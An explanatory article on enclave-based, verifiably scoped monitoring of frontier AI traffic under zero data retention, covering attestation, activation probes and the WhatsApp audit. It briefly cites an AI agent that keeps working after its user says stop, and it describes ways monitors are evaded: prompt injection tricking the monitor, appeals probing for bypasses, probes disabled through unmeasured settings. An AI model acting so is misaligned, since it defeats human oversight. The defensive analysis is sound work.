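A developer has to keep requests for a while to find misuse spread over many of them, but zero-data-retention contracts forbid this. Customers also can't see what the developer has set a monitor to detect. A bank might accept monitoring for cyberattacks, but it has only the developer's promise that nobody is using the same system to study its business. An enclave could help with both problems by searching the records where neither side can read them, and only for purposes both have approved.

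### What the companies offer now

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The rule changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations with zero data retention. In August, OpenAI said a new technique would let it serve its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

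OpenAI shares Anthropic's concern about misuse spread over many requests. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds three examples: attackers who coordinate several accounts, attackers who disguise dangerous work as routine research, and an AI agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop.

OpenAI's technique, Private Safety Processing, resembles Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated systems search related requests for patterns. The records stay in the customer's own storage, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the systems find something, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can share the underlying text if it wants to appeal. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review, because the law requires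 it to report them. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic's version had reached customers by late November.

These services greatly reduce what the developer's staff can read, but customers still depend on the developer. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for a particular model after written notice. It may then keep encrypted records that only automated systems review or, if it suspects severe risks, let its staff read the content its classifiers flag. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. Neither company's announcement describes a way for customers to verify what the automated systems look for. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that some companies are turning to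 open models because they want guaranteed control of their data.

### A monitor that needs two signatures

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a protocol in which neither side can change the monitor's purpose alone. Its designers call the device an auditor in a box. The box is an enclave, and the auditor is an open-weight language model that reads text. The protocol works as follows:

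1. The developer and the customer write a plan and both sign it. The plan fixes the permitted subjects, the exact code and prompts, and the form of the answer.
2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt records, and keeps the other, which decrypts them. Only the approved program on that chip can use the second key.
3. The developer encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted version.
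4. When the developer wants to search the records, it submits a question. A language model in the enclave compares the question with the published monitoring policy, and the enclave rejects any question that falls outside it.
5. The enclave decrypts the records and applies the approved question to them.
6. A filter looks for personal information, checks the result against the policy and releases only the agreed answer.

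In the designers' working example, the developer may ask only what percentage of a user's conversations are about work. The user can verify that the enclave released only that percentage. A question about the user's politics would fail at the fourth step, and no records would be accessed.

The plan would need different output rules to monitor for misuse. The example withholds results about groups smaller than three, which is sensible for usage statistics but could hide a lone attacker.

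The designers acknowledge that this isn't zero data retention. The records exist, and a flaw in the enclave could expose them. The third step has another weakness, because the developer's servers handle the conversation before encrypting it. A dishonest developer could keep a second, readable copy or run an undisclosed monitor while the model was answering. The model would also have to run in an enclave to rule that out.

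### How much a limited answer can reveal

The plan can restrict the answer to a single bit, yes or no. If the enclave releases one bit a week, the developer learns at most 52 bits a year. Ordinary fixed code can enforce this limit, so it holds even if the language model malfunctions or someone manipulates it.

Fifty-two bits can specify about three tokens of text. Identifying one account among a million takes about 20 bits, so a year's answers could identify two accounts and narrow down a third.

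The limit applies to each run, so the plan must also restrict how often the developer can ask. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions a week, the developer could learn 52,000 bits a year, roughly the size of 1,000 words of plain text. Errors can also reveal information, because an enclave that can answer yes, answer no or return nothing has three possible outputs. With one question a week, these carry up to 1.58 bits a week, or 82 a year.

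Even a yes-or-no answer can be valuable, such as whether a company is preparing a takeover. The customer therefore relies on the fourth step to block such questions, and that step depends on a language model's judgment. A developer might get an improper question through by wording it in the policy's terms.

One bit a week may also be too little for the developer. Suppose a customer has 10,000 sessions a week and the monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It will flag about 50 harmless sessions, so the answer to "did you flag anything?" will always be yes. The question could instead be whether more than 80 sessions raised an alert, which would almost never happen from false positives alone. But an intruder with 20 harmful sessions would usually go unnoticed. A better question would be about individual accounts, such as whether any one of them had ten alerts. If so, the enclave could send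 the account number to the customer's security staff. Even then, a weekly answer can't stop an attack in progress, so the developer would still need a monitor that runs while the model is answering.

### Appeals and the public record

A customer that receives a false alarm can appeal without showing the developer its text. The designers reason that if an alarm is wrong, there must be some fact that would show it. The customer can correct an error in the data, such as a misspelt name, and have the enclave repeat the test. It can also propose a second question, such as whether an apparent reference to a public figure is really the name of an internal product. Both sides must have approved the procedure, so neither can use an appeal to extract information or widen the search.

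The designers are too optimistic about some kinds of misuse when they conclude that the monitor can be more sensitive because innocent customers can clear themselves. A security tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and the difference between them may be a contract or an intention that appears nowhere in the records. Appeals also take staff time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes a similar point about Anthropic's service, which leaves the customer to staff the alert queue.

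A dishonest customer could use appeals to learn which small changes defeat the monitor. The protocol therefore keeps a public, uneditable record of rejected questions, appeals and their outcomes, with a few words on each successful correction but none of the underlying text. Someone searching for a way past the monitor would leave a long series of failures, unlike an honest customer, who would have an occasional successful appeal.

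The researchers have released a prototype that runs in a real enclave, but it isn't ready for private data. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' information, records may disappear when the enclave restarts, and no determined opponent has tested it.

### Replacing the text monitor with a probe

The prototype's example uses a language model with 31 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 62 gigabytes and fits on one H100. An activation monitor would need the activations of the model that served the customer, and stored text doesn't contain those.

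The enclave could recompute the activations with its own copy of the served model, but a frontier model would need far more hardware than the text monitor. It would be more practical to run the probe in the enclave that serves the model and add its score to each encrypted record. The auditor in a box could then search for suspicious patterns in the scores. Tinfoil's work with Pour Demain suggests that reading activations in an enclave is feasible for large models.

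Checking the monitor's purpose would be harder. A language model can compare a written question with a written policy, but nobody can tell from a probe's 5,120 weights whether it detects cyberattacks or political opinions. The plan could include the probe's hash, but that would only prove that nobody had replaced the probe since the signing, not what the probe detects.

The plan could specify the labelled examples and the training code instead of the probe's weights, so that the customer's representatives could inspect the examples without receiving the weights. The enclave would fit the probe and run it on agreed test conversations about politics, health and other forbidden subjects. If those scored higher than ordinary conversations, the enclave would reject the probe. This would catch a crude attempt to repurpose the monitor, although a probe might still respond to something that neither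 side had thought to test.

The developer would also have to keep the probe's weights out of the enclave's published program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that an enclave's program normally isn't secret, so it mustn't contain the model owner's secrets. The developer could instead load the probe as encrypted data, as it would load the model. The attestation would then have to cover that data, including the probe's layer and threshold. Gloria Z, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that computing hashes carelessly could give two quite different models the same hash.

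Model updates would create more paperwork. A signed plan for a text monitor can remain valid when the served model changes, but a plan for a probe may not. If a developer updated its model monthly and had 500 customers with signed plans, it would need 6,000 new signatures a year. The developer and its customers could avoid this by signing a procedure for refitting the probe, with a minimum recall that the refitted probe must reach before use. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates and appeals among the challenges of privately checking traffic.

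Customers' files can contain hidden instructions that trick a language model into giving the wrong verdict, and anyone can practise such tricks on a private copy of an open model. The designers suggest choosing at random from several models, so that a trick would have to work on all of them. A linear probe would have an advantage here because it doesn't follow written instructions, though an attacker may still find wording that lowers its score.

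### Whether every request reached the monitor

An enclave can show how it searched the records it received, but not that it received all of them. An outside auditor would want evidence that all traffic goes through the approved monitor, while the customer would want to know that no other monitor reads its traffic.

Gloria Z proposes running the entire path from prompt to answer inside attested enclaves whose code requires every prompt to pass through the safety classifiers. An auditor could request attestations from every server without seeing anyone's data. But a machine's operator could start a second virtual machine beside the first, with a different model or no monitoring, and the first couldn't detect it.

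Controlling the model's weights could narrow this gap. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights stay encrypted until a key-management system checks an enclave's attestation and releases the key. If that system released keys only to programs that included the approved probe, a server without that probe could not run the model from the encrypted copy. An auditor could also use the log of released keys as a list of servers to check.

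This works only if the developer has no other copy of the weights. Normally it has one, because it trained the model outside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two remedies for very dangerous models: training inside an enclave, or destroying the unencrypted copy afterwards. They also warn that if the key-management system belongs to an ordinary cloud account, someone who takes over that account's administrator login can change the rule for releasing keys.

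Auditors could also look for computing that the attestations don't account for. Gloria Z suggests comparing the declared work with a data centre's power use and network traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the network. The operator would commit to hashes of its records, and the auditor could later pick records at random for the operator to reveal inside a secure environment that repeats the computation. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But checking declared records can't reveal traffic that the operator left out, so the network taps are necessary.

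Repeated inspection by people is better suited to finding unknown systems. Under the auditor in a box proposal, an auditor with access to a developer's code and data would decide which questions matter and set up automated checks in an enclave. The auditor would then return periodically to confirm that the checks were still connected to the live service and to look for new gaps. METR staff already work in Anthropic's offices, and that arrangement could support something similar.

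Inspections can also miss lapses. An auditor who visited on one random day a month would have only about a 23% chance of being there during a week-long lapse. Records could reveal the lapse later if nobody had altered them. Comparing billing totals with monitoring totals would also help. If customers paid for 10 billion tokens and the probe scored 9.9 billion, the other 100 million would need an explanation. This comparison wouldn't cover the developer's internal use, which isn't billed.

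Cryptographic proofs could replace some of the trust in chips. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the developer proves mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model or the prompt. In principle, the proof could also cover the calculation of a probe's score. But Gloria Z puts the slowdown from generating proofs at "several orders of magnitude". If proving an answer took 1,000 times as long as producing it, a ten-second answer would take almost three hours to prove.

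The developer doesn't need to prove every answer. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which is mainly about checking AI companies' bills, describes signed receipts backed by either attestation or later proofs. With later proofs, the provider commits to a record of each request before it knows which requests the auditor will choose to check.

If proving an answer took 1,000 times as much computation as producing it, proving one answer in 10,000 would add about 10% to the computing bill. A service with a million answers a day would produce 100 proofs. If it had skipped the monitor for 1% of answers, the auditor would have a 63% chance of finding at least one skipped answer within a day and a better than 99.9% chance within a week. But the provider would have to retain the data needed for the proofs, presumably including the prompts. A customer with zero data retention would face the original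 problem again, unless only an enclave could decrypt that data.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the serving system | Which software each attested server runs | Servers that provide no attestation | 5% to 7% more time for GLM-5.1 in ordinary use, and up to twice the wait between tokens or more in some tests of another model |
| Repeated inspection | How the company routes its traffic, including through systems it didn't mention | Changes between visits | Weeks of skilled work for each review |
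| Cryptographic proof | That a particular answer came from the agreed calculation | Requests the provider never recorded | Roughly 1,000 times the computing or more for each proved answer |

The overhead of enclaves has been measured, while that of proofs has only been roughly described, but the gap is wide enough to make attestation the realistic choice for live traffic, with inspections to search for servers outside the system. Proofs also have a more basic limit, which is that properties such as compliance with a data policy are too open-ended to express easily in a zero-knowledge proof (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). A proof could establish that the server calculated w·h + b correctly, but not that w detects only cyberattacks.

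Encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it could keep prompts private without an enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) also used an enclave on an H100, after finding that existing privacy techniques either reduced quality or were far slower.

### The WhatsApp audit

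Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built one of the most ambitious enclave systems so that AI could summarise encrypted messages without Meta being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, which could have let attackers get around the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*).

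Four of the problems concerned attestation, and Meta fixed each of them:

- The enclave loaded some settings after the chip had measured the software, so the attestation didn't cover them. Meta now restricts those settings and rejects dangerous ones.
- The attestation also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. Meta added a check of these tables at start-up.
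- WhatsApp trusted the enclave's own report of which security updates it had. It now checks this against a certificate signed by AMD, which made the processor.
- An attacker could have reused an old attestation. Each one is now tied to a single connection.

Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, and explained why.

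The first problem is especially relevant to activation monitors. A host running Undercurrent uses a text file to set its probes' time limits and what happens if a probe fails. If an enclave loaded such a file after the measurement, the operator could switch the probe off without invalidating the attestation. Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurement is perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every setting that can affect the monitor, and confirm that changing any of them changes the attestation.

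Trail of Bits blames the flaws on the implementation rather than the basic idea of an enclave. It expects other companies to repeat the same mistakes, many of which Meta could have found by testing what happens when a component misbehaves. The firm sells audits, so it has an interest in recommending them, but Meta is well funded and had strong reasons to be careful, and it still missed eight serious flaws. A customer who relied on a valid attestation alone would have missed them too. The hardware still doesn't fully protect against sophisticated physical attacks, and outsiders still can't easily reproduce all of WhatsApp's enclave software.

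### Hardware that outsiders can't inspect

An auditor can read an enclave's source code, but can't examine most of the chip used to verify that the enclave is running that code. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with using enclaves to oversee AI. Chip companies keep their designs and manufacturing largely secret, and even an auditor allowed into a factory would become one more party that everyone else had to trust.

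The signing keys are the hardest part, because anyone who could certify keys in the manufacturer's name could forge an attestation without owning a chip. Spreading that power over several organisations would make fraud harder. Another approach is to derive a chip's identity from tiny physical variations from manufacturing, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to install a key.

Some companies and research groups publish designs for the security-critical parts of chips. Examples include OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and some open designs are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Outsiders can check a published design for errors, but they must still trust that the factory built the chip to that design.

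How much this matters depends on who might cheat. A bank worried that a developer's staff might read its prompts can probably trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which would risk much of their business by helping the staff do so. Two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty couldn't rely on chips from one side's companies, and each would physically control the machines it was supposed to be unable to tamper with. Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand for private AI will pay for much of the security work, but concedes that companies gain little from defending against such powerful opponents.

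Model size adds another difficulty. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, spread over many processors. Their design treats those processors as a single device and does not cover the security of the connections between them. Gloria Z notes that researchers have demonstrated promising verification methods with a small model in an ordinary processor's enclave, but that these methods still need testing on frontier models. The GLM-5.1 trial partly met that need. A frontier service would need thousands of such machines, each with an attestation that someone checks, and software that sends no requests to machines that fail the check.
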